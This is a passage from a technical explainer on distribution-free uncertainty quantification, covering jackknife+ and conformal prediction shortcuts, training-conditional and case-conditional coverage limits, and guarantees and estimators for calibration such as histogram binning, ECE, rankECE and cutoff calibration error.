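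QOOB also has a coverage guarantee of 1 − 2α if the number of trees is random in the same way. The experiments fixed the number of trees at 100 and used 768 training points and 100 repetitions. The table gives average widths on three of the six main data sets, in each data set's own units.

| Method | Blog comments | Concrete strength | Superconductivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, mean prediction | 25.54 | 22.29 | 54.46 |
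| 8-fold cross-conformal, mean prediction | 24.83 | 19.23 | 50.30 |
| Out-of-bag cross-conformal, mean prediction | 24.76 | 18.69 | 49.31 |
| Split conformal, quantile prediction | 12.22 | 21.45 | 39.59 |
| QOOB | 14.43 | 18.19 | 37.04 |

On the concrete data, most of the improvement came from using all the data for fitting. On the blog data, it came from predicting quantiles. QOOB gave the shortest intervals on three of the six data sets, and the split quantile method did so on the other three, including the blog data. QOOB's coverage was 91% to 93%, so some of its intervals were wider than necessary. With 100 or fewer training points, QOOB gave shorter intervals than the split quantile method on all six data sets.

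### Getting leave-one-out models from a single fit

For some algorithms, a formula gives all n leave-one-out models exactly. In least squares, the prediction for a new case is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Let hᵢ(x) be the weight of Yᵢ in the full model's prediction for x. Now replace Yᵢ with the value that the leave-one-out model predicts for it, and refit. The result is the leave-one-out model itself, because a point that already lies exactly on the fitted line doesn't pull the line anywhere. Changing one outcome changes the prediction by hᵢ(x) times the size of the change, so

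μ̂₋ᵢ(x) = μ̂(x) − hᵢ(x) · Sᵢ, where Sᵢ = Yᵢ − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ).

Setting x = Xᵢ and solving for Sᵢ gives

Sᵢ = (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)) / (1 − hᵢ(Xᵢ)).

For the nine numbers, every weight is 1/9. The full model's error on the response 1 is 1 − 5 = −4, so S₁ is −4 divided by 8/9, or −4.5. The leave-one-out prediction is 5 + 4.5/9 = 5.5, as in the earlier table.

The same formulas work for ridge regression with a fixed penalty, and Barber and colleagues list similar shortcuts for kernel ridge regression, kernel smoothing and smoothing splines. The intervals are the same as those from n separate fits, so the 1 − 2α guarantee still holds. The formula for Sᵢ fails when hᵢ(Xᵢ) is 1, as in least squares with as many features as training points, because it then divides zero by zero.

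Other models need an approximation. Influence functions estimate how the parameters would change without point i from the slope of that point's loss and the curvature of the total loss, both at the fitted model. When the response 1 is left out of the nine numbers, this method estimates the prediction as 5 + 4/9, or about 5.44, while refitting gives exactly 5.5. The small error comes from using the curvature of all nine points instead of the remaining eight.

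The error can be much larger when a model overfits. In least squares, a point with hᵢ(Xᵢ) = 0.9 has a true leave-one-out residual ten times its training residual, but the influence approximation gives only 1.9 times. Also removing the point's contribution to the curvature of the loss makes the approximation exact for least squares, but not for models in general. An approximate residual has no automatic guarantee, because it doesn't come from a model fitted without the point. The theorem in *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* provides a guarantee, but only for the approximation used in that paper.

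### Faster full conformal prediction

Similar shortcuts apply to full conformal prediction, which has the stronger coverage guarantee of 1 − α. In ridge regression with a fixed penalty, every residual is a linear function of the candidate outcome y, so the new case's absolute residual can cross another point's at no more than two values of y. Checking these values, at most 2n for each new case, gives the exact prediction set without a grid of candidate outcomes, so the 1 − α guarantee still holds.

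When no such formula exists, users often test only candidates between the smallest and largest training outcomes. If the data are exchangeable, a new outcome falls outside that range with probability at most 2/(n + 1), or about 1% for 200 training points, so the restriction lowers coverage by at most that amount. It saves little computation because each remaining candidate still needs its own fit.

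*Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* trains the network once and, instead of refitting it, uses an influence approximation to estimate how adding the new case with each possible outcome would change it. This needs no held-out data, but the exact guarantee applies only to residuals from real refits, so coverage depends on how accurate the approximation is.

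The table compares the cheaper methods with the jackknife+ and with split and full conformal prediction.

| Method | Model fits | Guaranteed coverage | Usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 1 − α | About 1 − α, often with wider intervals |
| Jackknife+ | n | 1 − 2α | About 1 − α |
| CV+ | K | 1 − 2α, less at most √(2/n) | 1 − α or slightly more, with slightly wider intervals than the jackknife+ |
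| Cross-conformal | K | Same as CV+ | Similar to CV+, never larger, sometimes with gaps |
| Cross-conformal with e-values | K | 1 − α | Sets can be much wider |
| Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | B, none beyond the ensemble | 1 − 2α if B is random | About 1 − α in the original tests, far lower in the Parkinson's study |
| QOOB | One forest | 1 − 2α if the number of trees is random | Slightly above 1 − α, with short intervals |
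| Jackknife+ with exact formulas | 1 | 1 − 2α | Identical to the jackknife+ |
| Jackknife+ with influence approximations | 1 | None in general; 1 − 2α in the limit for one version | Close to the jackknife+ unless the model overfits badly |
| Full conformal | One per new case and candidate value | 1 − α | About 1 − α, or more if the model overfits |
| Full conformal with influence approximations | 1 | None exactly | Aims at 1 − α, depending on the approximation |

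## Does the guarantee hold for one training set or one case?

An estate agent who has computed jackknife+ intervals from 200 past sales will rely on those same sales for every new house. What matters to the agent is therefore training-conditional coverage, the share of future houses whose intervals contain the true price, given the training data at hand. Marginal coverage averages this share over all the training sets that the agent might have drawn. If D stands for the training data and miss(D) for the resulting miss rate over future cases, marginal coverage of 1 − α means only that

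E[miss(D)] ≤ α.

At α = 0.1, a 1 − α coverage guarantee would hold if 90% of training sets gave intervals that always contained the price and the other 10% gave intervals that never did. An agent with one of the bad training sets would get a wrong interval for every house. The jackknife+ has a weaker guarantee of 1 − 2α, which allows twice as many bad training sets.

### An algorithm that fails for some training sets

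Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, proved that the jackknife+ can come close to this worst case. For any n of at least 2 and any distribution with continuous features, they construct a symmetric algorithm for which

P( miss(D) ≥ 1 − 1/n² ) ≥ α − 6√(log n / n).

With a million training points and α = 0.1, at least 7.7% of training sets then give almost no coverage. Below roughly 38,000 points, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The same bound applies to full conformal prediction, although its marginal guarantee is the full 1 − α.

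The construction uses modular arithmetic. In a simplified version, every outcome lies between −1 and 1, and a rule turns each case's features into a whole number from 00 to 99, all equally likely. To predict a case, the algorithm adds the case's number to the numbers of all its training points and keeps only the last two digits of the sum. It predicts 0 if those digits are below 09, and 2 otherwise. The order of the training points doesn't affect the sum, so the algorithm is symmetric.

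Now take a large training set whose numbers add up to a total ending in 04, and run the jackknife+ at α = 0.1.

1. When a leave-one-out model predicts the point it did not see, it adds the missing number back and gets the full total, which ends in 04. Every model therefore predicts 0 for its own missing point, and every residual is below 1.
2. When the models predict a new case, each of them lacks a different number, so their sums have all possible endings. About 91% of the models predict 2.
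3. The lower ends from those models are above 2 − 1 = 1. Because more than 90% of the lower ends are this high, the interval's lower limit is also above 1, and the interval misses every possible outcome.

The total ends in 00 to 08 for 9% of training sets, and the intervals fail completely for all of them. For the other 91%, every residual is above 1, and the intervals cover about 99% of outcomes. Average coverage is therefore about 90%, so a simulation that reported only the average would not reveal the failures.

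Bian and Barber call the algorithms in their proof "extremely unrealistic", because one extra training point can change the predictions greatly. The proof shows that exchangeability and symmetry alone can't guarantee coverage for one training set, but it doesn't show that coverage fails in ordinary use.

### What held-out errors guarantee

Split conformal prediction does have a guarantee for one data set, which Vovk proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). If the data are independent draws and n₁ of them are held out, then, except with probability at most δ,

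miss(D) ≤ α + √( log(1/δ) / (2n₁) ).

With 1,000 held-out points and δ = 0.1, the last term is 0.034, so at a target of 90%, at least 90% of data sets have coverage of 86.6% or more. To get at least 90% coverage from 90% of data sets, a user can run the method at α = 0.066 instead of 0.1. Guarantees with two percentages of this kind date back to Samuel Wilks and Abraham Wald's work on "tolerance limits" in the 1940s.

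A direct calculation is more precise for small held-out sets. With ten held-out points and a 90% target, the quantile rule picks the largest of the ten errors. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten are among the smallest 85% of the model's errors, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. The table gives the corresponding limits for larger sets.

| Held-out points | Chance that coverage is below 85%, at most |
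|---|---|
| 10 | 19.7% |
| 50 | 11.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that this variation can endanger patients. The marginal guarantee holds for held-out sets of any size, which may lead clinicians to think that a few labelled cases are enough. But the guarantee averages over fresh held-out sets, while a hospital would usually choose its threshold once and apply it to many patients.

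To demonstrate the problem, they trained a classifier on 10,000 images of nine types of colon tissue. They computed thresholds from many separate held-out sets of 10 to 200 images, with a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was above 90%, as the theory predicts. But 19% of the sets with ten images gave coverage below 85%, in line with the calculation above. With 200 images per set, this shortfall disappeared.

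Kladny and colleagues recommend larger held-out sets and guarantees that apply to the particular held-out set in use. They also want researchers to explain to clinicians and regulators what coverage means in practice, and to develop methods that give useful guarantees with little data. They consider existing guarantees for one held-out set useful only when that set is very large. Whether it must be very large depends on how much precision the user needs. With about 200 cases, coverage is unlikely to fall below 85%, but it takes roughly 1,500 cases to keep coverage above 89% in nine out of ten held-out sets.

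### Why independent errors matter

CV+ also has a guarantee for one training set, though a weaker one. Bian and Barber prove that with K folds of m points each, except with probability at most δ,

miss(D) ≤ 2α + √( 2 log(K/δ) / m ).

With 10,000 training points in ten folds of 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the last term is 0.096, so the guaranteed coverage at α = 0.1 is only 70.4%. With 200 sales in ten folds, it falls to about 12%. With one point per fold, as in the jackknife+, the formula's upper limit on the miss rate exceeds 100%, so it guarantees no coverage.

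Both guarantees depend on independent errors. Split conformal prediction fits the model without the held-out points, so, given the model, its errors on them are independent draws from the same distribution as its errors on future cases. As the number of held-out points grows, the quantile of these errors gets closer to the true quantile. The same is true within each fold of CV+, because one model produces all m errors and was fitted without those points. The CV+ bound is looser because all K folds must be accurate at once, and because averaging their p-values introduces the factor of 2.

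In the jackknife+, each point helps train the models that predict the others, so the residuals can rise and fall together. In the example with the last two digits, a single total determines whether all the residuals are below 1 or all are above it. Adding more residuals of this kind doesn't bring their quantile closer to the right value. Full conformal prediction has the same weakness, because every point, including the new case, helps train the model that produces all the residuals.

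### A simulation with an ordinary algorithm

Bian and Barber then tested whether a realistic algorithm could also cause large differences between training sets. They used ridge regression with a penalty of 0.0001, which made it almost the same as least squares. The outcomes were a linear function of normally distributed features, plus normal noise. Each trial had 500 training points and 1,000 test cases, and the target coverage was 90%. They ran 200 trials each with 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 features.

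This algorithm is unstable when the number of features is close to the number of points used to fit the model. The methods fit their models to different numbers of points, so the instability occurs at different numbers of features.

| Method | Points used for each model | Unstable at | Miss rates in the unstable setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, half held out | 250 | 250 features | Close to 10% across training sets |
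| CV+ with 20 folds | 475 | 500 features | Consistently far below 10% |
| Jackknife+ | 499 | 500 features | Highly variable, and well above 10% for a large share of training sets |
| Full conformal | 501 | 500 features | Highly variable, and well above 10% for a large share of training sets |

In the stable settings, the miss rates of all four methods stayed near 10%. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of a 10% miss rate is about one percentage point, so chance in the choice of test cases can't explain the results for 500 features.

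In its original simulation, the jackknife+ had average coverage of about 90% with an unstable algorithm, but these results mean that the average could have included training sets with much lower coverage.

### What stability adds

The simulation led Bian and Barber to suggest that stability, meaning that removing one training point rarely changes a prediction by much, might be enough to prevent these failures. Steinberger and Leeb (2018), in *Conditional predictive inference for high-dimensional stable algorithms*, had already proved that the older jackknife's coverage for a given training set is close to the target when the algorithm is sufficiently stable. Their results include linear models in which the number of features grows in proportion to the number of training points.

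Liang and Barber confirmed the conjecture for the jackknife+ and full conformal prediction in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*. Let β be the average change in the prediction for a new case when m extra points are added to the n − 1 points behind a leave-one-out model. If the user widens the jackknife+ interval by γ at each end, then

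miss(D) < α + 3√( log(1/δ) / (2 min(n, m)) ) + 2∛(2β/γ),

except with probability at most 3δ + ∛(2β/γ).

The proof uses the m extra points as an imaginary test set to measure the intervals' miss rate. Measuring this rate accurately takes many points, so m has to be large. The proof then compares each leave-one-out model with one also trained on the test points. Stability keeps the two models' predictions close together, and the second model treats training and test points alike.

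For moderate samples, the bound is loose. With α = 0.1, m = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and at least 1,000 training points, the theorem would guarantee only 75.6% coverage for 97% of training sets, even if the extra points changed no prediction. The result is more useful for large samples. If the effect of adding a single point shrinks to zero as n grows, the chance that miss(D) exceeds α by any fixed amount also shrinks to zero, provided the user widens the interval slightly. The jackknife+ doesn't need the widening if the outcome has a bounded probability density. Full conformal prediction may still need it, because its prediction sets can have many gaps, so even a small widening could enlarge them a lot.

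Under stronger forms of stability, the guarantee tightens faster as the training set grows. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) studies algorithms whose predictions all change only slightly when one training point is removed, whatever the data. Ridge regression is an example if the features and outcomes are bounded. Its excess miss rate then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/5) from the theorem of Liang and Barber, so halving the excess takes four times as much data instead of 32 times as much. Unlike the slower bound, the faster one depends on the number of features and gets worse as that number grows.

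Amann, Leeb and Steinberger show in *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) that, for stable algorithms, the jackknife and the jackknife+ become equivalent in large samples. Amann (2025), in *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*, extends the comparison to full conformal prediction and to cross-conformal prediction with one point per fold. For stable algorithms, all four methods have the same training-conditional guarantee in the limit if they measure error on points that the model has not seen. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026), which studies data that arrive one case at a time, still relies on this kind of stability assumption for full conformal prediction.

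Users can rarely confirm that a complex algorithm is stable, but they can measure the intervals' coverage on held-out labelled cases. With 200 such cases, a measured coverage of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Holding out these cases leaves less data for fitting, which removes part of the jackknife+'s advantage over split conformal prediction.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every case

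Coverage for one training set is still an average over future cases. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are under 50 and half are older. If the intervals contain the outcome for 100% of the younger patients and 80% of the older ones, overall coverage is 90%. But an older patient faces twice the advertised risk of a miss, and a larger training set won't necessarily reduce that risk.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, perhaps by 10 to 15 mmHg. Patients would prefer such statements to have case-conditional coverage, which holds for people with exactly their own features:

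P( Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ = x ) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

Vovk, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), proved that no informative method can guarantee coverage for each individual case under every distribution when the features are continuous. Any method with such a guarantee must produce prediction sets of infinite expected length at almost every x.

The reason is that a finite data set can't rule out an exception at one exact point. Suppose a method has the guarantee. For any feature value x and any outcome y, however implausible, there could be a second population that is the same as the real one, except that one patient in a million has exactly the features x, and all such patients have the outcome y. The guarantee also applies to this population, so the prediction set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.

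The chance that a training set of 200 patients includes any of these exceptional patients is at most 200 in a million, or 0.02%. The method therefore can't distinguish the two populations, so in the real population its set at x must also contain y with probability at least 1 − α − 0.0002. The last term shrinks to zero as the exceptional patients become rarer. Since y could be any number, the set must contain each possible value, whether a fall of 12 mmHg or a fall of a million, with probability at least 1 − α. This is no better than returning the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

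The argument applies to every distribution with continuous features, so a method with this guarantee gives useless answers even on easy data. Researchers can avoid this by assuming that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the features. Coverage at each x can then approach the target as the sample grows, but the guarantee is no longer distribution-free. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at given features.

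### Guarantees for groups of cases

Split conformal prediction can guarantee coverage within each of a few groups chosen in advance. In the clinic, it could compute one error quantile from held-out patients under 50 and another from those 50 or older, which would guarantee 90% coverage in each group. Each group needs at least nine held-out cases for a finite interval at this level. The number of cases needed grows quickly when each combination of features is its own group. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 groups, which would need at least 9,216 held-out cases.

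A more ambitious goal is to guarantee coverage in every group above a certain size, without naming the groups in advance. Suppose the doctor wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage achieve this. They miss at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if all the misses fell in one group with 10% of patients, the intervals would still cover 95% of that group. Split conformal prediction needs at least 199 held-out cases for a finite interval at this level, and with exactly 199 it must use the largest of their errors.

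Such intervals are usually very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can meaningfully reduce their expected length. The requirement is so demanding because it includes arbitrary groups of patients who have nothing in common, while a patient would normally care only about coverage among similar people. Barber and colleagues therefore restrict the groups, for instance to patients within some distance of a given set of features, and adapt split conformal prediction to guarantee coverage in each one. How narrow the intervals can be then depends on how complex the collection of groups is.

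Another approach replaces groups with weights. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, from November 2026, describes the condition

E[ h(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and h is a function of the features. If h is 1 for patients over 50 and 0 for everyone else, the condition requires coverage of exactly 1 − α among patients over 50. Other choices of h can give weight to patients gradually, such as more weight with each year of age. Users can also group cases by the model's prediction instead of by their features, which brings the guarantee closer to that of a calibrated score.

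## What can be guaranteed for a calibrated confidence score?

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage of 1 − α for any model and any data distribution. Gupta and colleagues proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that a comparable guarantee for calibration is possible only if many cases share the same score.

Suppose a hospital has a model that gives each patient a score f(X) between 0 and 1 for having a disease, along with n held-out patients whose diagnoses it knows. Recalibration uses the held-out patients to replace f(X) with a better score, h(X). No finite amount of data can make h perfectly calibrated. Even giving every patient the same score would require knowing the exact frequency of the disease in the population. Gupta and colleagues therefore allow a small error. A score h is (ε, α)-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − α,

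|E[Y | h(X)] − h(X)| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a new patient has at least a 90% chance of getting a score within 5 percentage points of the true frequency of the disease among patients with that score. α limits how often a score is off by more than ε, not how often a prediction misses the outcome. This probability is over the random draw of both the held-out data and the new patient. A distribution-free guarantee must hold for every distribution and every original model f.

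### Calibration as a confidence interval

A confidence interval, unlike a prediction interval, is meant to contain a fixed but unknown property of the population. Here that property is E[Y | f(X)], the frequency of the disease among patients with a given score.

If f is (ε, α)-calibrated, the interval from f(X) − ε to f(X) + ε contains this frequency with probability at least 1 − α. With ε = 0.05, a score of 0.8 gives a confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.85. Conversely, the midpoints of such confidence intervals can serve as new scores, which are (ε, α)-calibrated with ε equal to half the width of the widest interval.

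The converse requires different original scores to keep different midpoints, a condition that Gupta and colleagues leave out. Suppose 90% of patients have a score at which the true frequency is 0.6, the other 10% have a score at which it is 1, and both groups get the interval [0.4, 0.6]. The interval contains the true frequency for 90% of patients, but everyone's new score is the midpoint, 0.5, while the overall frequency is 0.64, so the error is 0.14 instead of at most 0.1. Moving the midpoints apart by a tiny amount fixes this. The impossibility result below uses only the first direction, from calibration to intervals.

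### Why the interval must stay wide

Suppose the scores vary continuously, so no two patients have the same score, and a method uses 1,000 held-out patients to produce confidence intervals that are valid for every distribution. Gupta and colleagues show that these intervals must also contain the patients' actual outcomes, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α.

To see why, we can draw a billion patients from the population and treat them as a population of their own. Each score belongs to a single patient, so the frequency of the disease at that score is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including this one, so for patients drawn from this new population, the intervals must contain the outcome itself with probability at least 1 − α.

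A sample of 1,001 patients from the list differs from a sample from the original population only if it includes someone twice, which has a probability of about 0.05%. The intervals must therefore contain the outcome with probability at least 1 − α − 0.0005 in the original population, and a longer list makes the last term as small as we like.

Now suppose the disease is a fair coin toss whatever the score. The true frequency is 0.5 everywhere, so the ideal confidence interval has no width. But a distribution-free interval must contain 0.5 with probability at least 1 − α, and also the outcome with probability at least 1 − α. It contains both with probability at least 1 − 2α, and is then at least 0.5 wide. Its average width is therefore at least

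0.5 · (1 − 2α) = 0.5 − α.

At α = 0.1, that is 0.4, however many held-out patients there are.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Two popular ways to recalibrate a model produce continuous scores. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve that converts old scores into new ones. Temperature scaling, which is common for neural networks, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, both methods keep the scores in the same order and never give two different scores the same new value. The patients who share a new score are therefore the same ones who shared an old score, so

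E[Y | h(X)] = E[Y | f(X)].

If either method had a distribution-free guarantee with error ε, the interval h(X) ± ε would be a distribution-free confidence interval of width 2ε. That width must be at least 0.5 − α, so ε must be at least 0.2 when α = 0.1. Even with unlimited data, the best possible guarantee for a score of 0.7 would then be that the true frequency is between 0.5 and 0.9.

These methods can still work well in most cases, although this result limits what users can prove about them. In the imaginary list, patients with almost identical scores can have opposite outcomes, but in real data the frequency of a disease probably changes smoothly with a good score. If it does, a smooth curve can estimate that frequency well, but users can't confirm the smoothness from the data alone.

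Platt scaling can also fail because the true relationship between scores and outcome probabilities may not follow a logistic curve. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with only four possible scores in which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with infinite data. The paper also extends the impossibility result to any procedure, not just those that preserve the order of the scores. If a procedure guarantees a small average calibration error for every distribution, then when outcomes are random enough, its scores must usually be piecewise constant over most cases, with at most about n² different values.

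### Histogram binning

Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed a method in 2001 that does allow a guarantee. Histogram binning works as follows.

1. Sort the held-out cases by their score f(X) and divide them into B bins of roughly equal size.
2. In each bin, compute the fraction of cases with Y = 1.
3. Give each new case the fraction for the bin that its score falls into.

If the bins are fixed before the user looks at the outcomes, the outcomes in a bin are like independent tosses of one biased coin, and the fraction of heads estimates the bias. Let πᵦ be the true frequency in bin b, π̂ᵦ the observed fraction, Nᵦ the number of held-out cases in the bin, and Vᵦ = π̂ᵦ(1 − π̂ᵦ) the variance of their outcomes. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every bin satisfies

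|πᵦ − π̂ᵦ| ≤ √( 2Vᵦ ln(3B/α) / Nᵦ ) + 3 ln(3B/α) / Nᵦ.

With ten bins, 1,000 cases in the smallest bin, outcomes split evenly between yes and no, and α = 0.1, ln(3B/α) is ln 300, or about 5.7, and Vᵦ is 0.25. The first term is 0.053 and the second is 0.017, so the error is at most about 0.07. The limit is tighter in bins where the outcome is nearly certain. If only 1% of the 1,000 cases have the disease, the limit is about 0.028.

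The first proof for bins of equal size used some of the held-out cases to set the boundaries and the rest to compute the fractions. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, calculated that this version needs about 17,500 held-out cases to guarantee ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1 with ten bins. They then proved that splitting the data is unnecessary. Once the boundaries are known, the cases between two of them behave like fresh independent draws from that range of scores, so the same data can serve both purposes. If the cases on the boundaries don't count towards the fractions, then with probability at least 1 − α every bin has an error of at most

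ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) ).

With this approach, 2,900 cases are enough for all ten bins to be within 0.1 of the true frequency at once. On a data set of 30,000 credit card customers, where the task was to predict who would default, the method needed about 500 held-out customers to give scores within 0.1 of the true frequency at least 90% of the time. The version that splits the data needed 1,000.

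Binning makes the scores coarse. If 0.71 and 0.79 fall into the same bin, patients with those scores get the same new score, even if their risks differ. More bins would separate them but leave fewer cases in each bin. The table shows the guaranteed error from the formula above at α = 0.1.

| Bins | Error with 1,000 held-out cases | Error with 10,000 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
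| 5 | 0.108 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.164 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 0.247 | 0.077 |
| 50 | 0.426 | 0.132 |
| 100 | 0.650 | 0.196 |

A single bin has the best guarantee, but it gives every patient the same score, the overall frequency of the disease. Gupta and Ramdas suggest about five bins for 1,000 cases, ten for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, and describe the balance between a better guarantee and more informative scores as subjective.

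*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) combines binning with a smooth curve. The method first fits a curve, as Platt scaling does, and then gives each case the average value of the curve in its bin instead of the average outcome. The curve's values vary less within a bin than the outcomes do, so the method needs less data. With 100 bins, its calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning on one set of images and about five times lower on another. However, its guarantee is relative to the best curve in the chosen family, so it allows a large error if no curve in that family fits well.

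### Why coverage is easier to guarantee

Split conformal prediction works with continuous scores because coverage can be checked directly on held-out data. Each held-out outcome either falls inside its prediction set or doesn't, and pooling these results across all scores gives an estimate of the overall miss rate. Calibration depends on how often the event occurs at each score, which can't be observed directly. If every score is different, the data contain only one outcome, 0 or 1, for estimating each frequency. Binning solves this by grouping cases and giving each group a single score.

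Informative prediction sets with guaranteed coverage are therefore possible for any score, but guaranteed calibration is possible only for coarse scores.

Once obtained, though, calibrated scores give more information about each score level than marginal coverage does. In the example with ten bins and an error of 0.07, the guarantee holds for every bin, including the highest. It also holds for the particular held-out set in use, with probability at least 90% over the random draw of that set.

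### Measuring the calibration of continuous scores

A user may prefer to keep continuous scores and check on held-out data how well calibrated they are. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the score and the frequency at that score:

ECE(f) = E| E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |.

Suppose 90% of cases have a score of 0.2 and a true frequency of 0.3, while the other 10% have a score of 0.8 and a true frequency of 0.6. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11.

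For continuous scores, analysts usually estimate the ECE by sorting cases into bins and comparing each bin's average score with its fraction of positive outcomes. This can hide errors, because scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low in the same bin. Suppose patients' scores are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, and patients have the disease exactly when the fourth decimal digit of their score is odd. A bin containing all the patients has an average score of 0.5 and a disease frequency of 0.5, so the estimated ECE is zero. But the actual disease frequency at each score is 0 or 1, so the true ECE is about 0.5.

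Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, binning never increases the measured calibration error. They also show that for any choice of bins, some distribution has a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. Binning also understated the error of a real image classifier that they had recalibrated with Platt scaling. With 15 bins, a common choice, its root-mean-square calibration error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large.

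Using more bins can make the estimate too high instead. Each bin then has fewer cases, so its observed fraction differs more from the true frequency by chance, and the estimate counts this difference as miscalibration. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates the effect for perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. With K bins and n cases, the average estimate of the squared error is about K/(6n) when the bins contain many cases each. With one bin for every 20 cases, this is 1/120, equivalent to a typical gap of about 9 percentage points, however large the sample. This upward bias explains why *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes binned estimates as tending to be too high, whereas Kumar and colleagues warn that they are too low. When scores are already coarse, errors don't cancel within a bin, so only the upward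 bias from noise remains, and it shrinks as each bin gets more cases.

No estimator can avoid the problem entirely. Chatterjee and Barber adapt an earlier result to show that if the scores can take every value in some range around 0.5, any estimator of the squared error is off by at least 0.125 on average for some distribution, regardless of the sample size. For example, suppose outcomes in the original population are coin tosses and every score is close to 0.5. The squared error is then close to 0 in the population but close to 0.25 on the imaginary list of patients. Samples from the two are almost indistinguishable, so no estimate can be close to both values. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), the sample size needed to estimate the ECE can grow with the square root of the number of possible cases, and that number is unlimited if the features are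 continuous.

### Estimates that avoid bins

Given this limit, two methods from 2026 aim to keep any systematic error in one direction. Berta and colleagues' V-ECE uses part of the data to train a second model that predicts whether each score is too low or too high. On the remaining data, it averages Y − f(X) over the cases where the second model predicts "too low" and f(X) − Y over the cases where it predicts "too high". The expected result equals the ECE if the second model is always right, and any mistakes lower it, so on average V-ECE doesn't overestimate the ECE. Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on realistic test problems with known calibration errors, and V-ECE was among the most accurate.

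Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE doesn't need a second model. It sorts the n cases by score, multiplies each case's error, Y − f(X), by the next case's error, and divides the sum of the products by n. For calibrated scores, the errors of neighbouring cases are unrelated, so the products average zero. If scores in some range are too high, neighbouring errors there tend to both be negative, so their products tend to be positive. On average, rankECE is never above the true squared calibration error and falls short of it by at most (v + 1)/n, where v is the total amount the miscalibration rises and falls as the score increases.

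Suppose the true frequency alternates 25 times between 0.2 above the score and 0.2 below it. The squared error is 0.04. With 10,000 cases, the average rankECE is between 0.0379 and 0.04, while the binned error with ten bins is at most 0.016 before sampling noise. A single rankECE estimate can still be far off, because at this sample size its sampling error is only proven to be below about 0.028 with 90% confidence.

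Chatterjee and Barber also tested rankECE on four language models that classified product reviews as positive or negative. With samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews, rankECE came much closer than the ordinary binned estimates to a reference value calculated from 50,000 reviews. The reference value was also a binned estimate, corrected for noise, because nobody knows the true error for real reviews.

### Measures that support decisions

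Rossellini and colleagues ask that a measure of calibration be testable and actionable. It is testable if it can be estimated reliably from data for any distribution. It is actionable if a small value guarantees that a user who treats the scores as true probabilities will make nearly the best decisions the scores allow.

ECE is actionable but not testable. Suppose the losses from treating a healthy patient and from missing a sick one are scaled to add up to 1, and a doctor treats every patient whose score is at least the first loss. Adjusting the scores before applying this rule could then reduce the doctor's average loss by at most the ECE.

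An alternative called the distance from calibration is testable but not actionable. It measures how much the scores would have to change, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. Suppose 75% of patients have a disease, and a model gives 0.749 to everyone who has it and 0.751 to everyone who doesn't. Changing every score to 0.75 would make the scores perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.001. But a doctor who treats patients with scores of 0.75 or more would treat all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones.

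As a compromise, Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error. For any range of scores I, it adds up the errors of the cases in that range and divides by the total number of cases. The measure is the largest result for any range:

max over I of | E[ (Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) ∈ I} ] |,

where 1{f(X) ∈ I} is 1 if the score is in the range and 0 otherwise. If 10% of patients score above 0.8 and the disease is 20 percentage points rarer among them than their scores imply, that range gives a value of 0.02. The focus on ranges suits medical guidelines, which often divide patients into low, medium and high risk.

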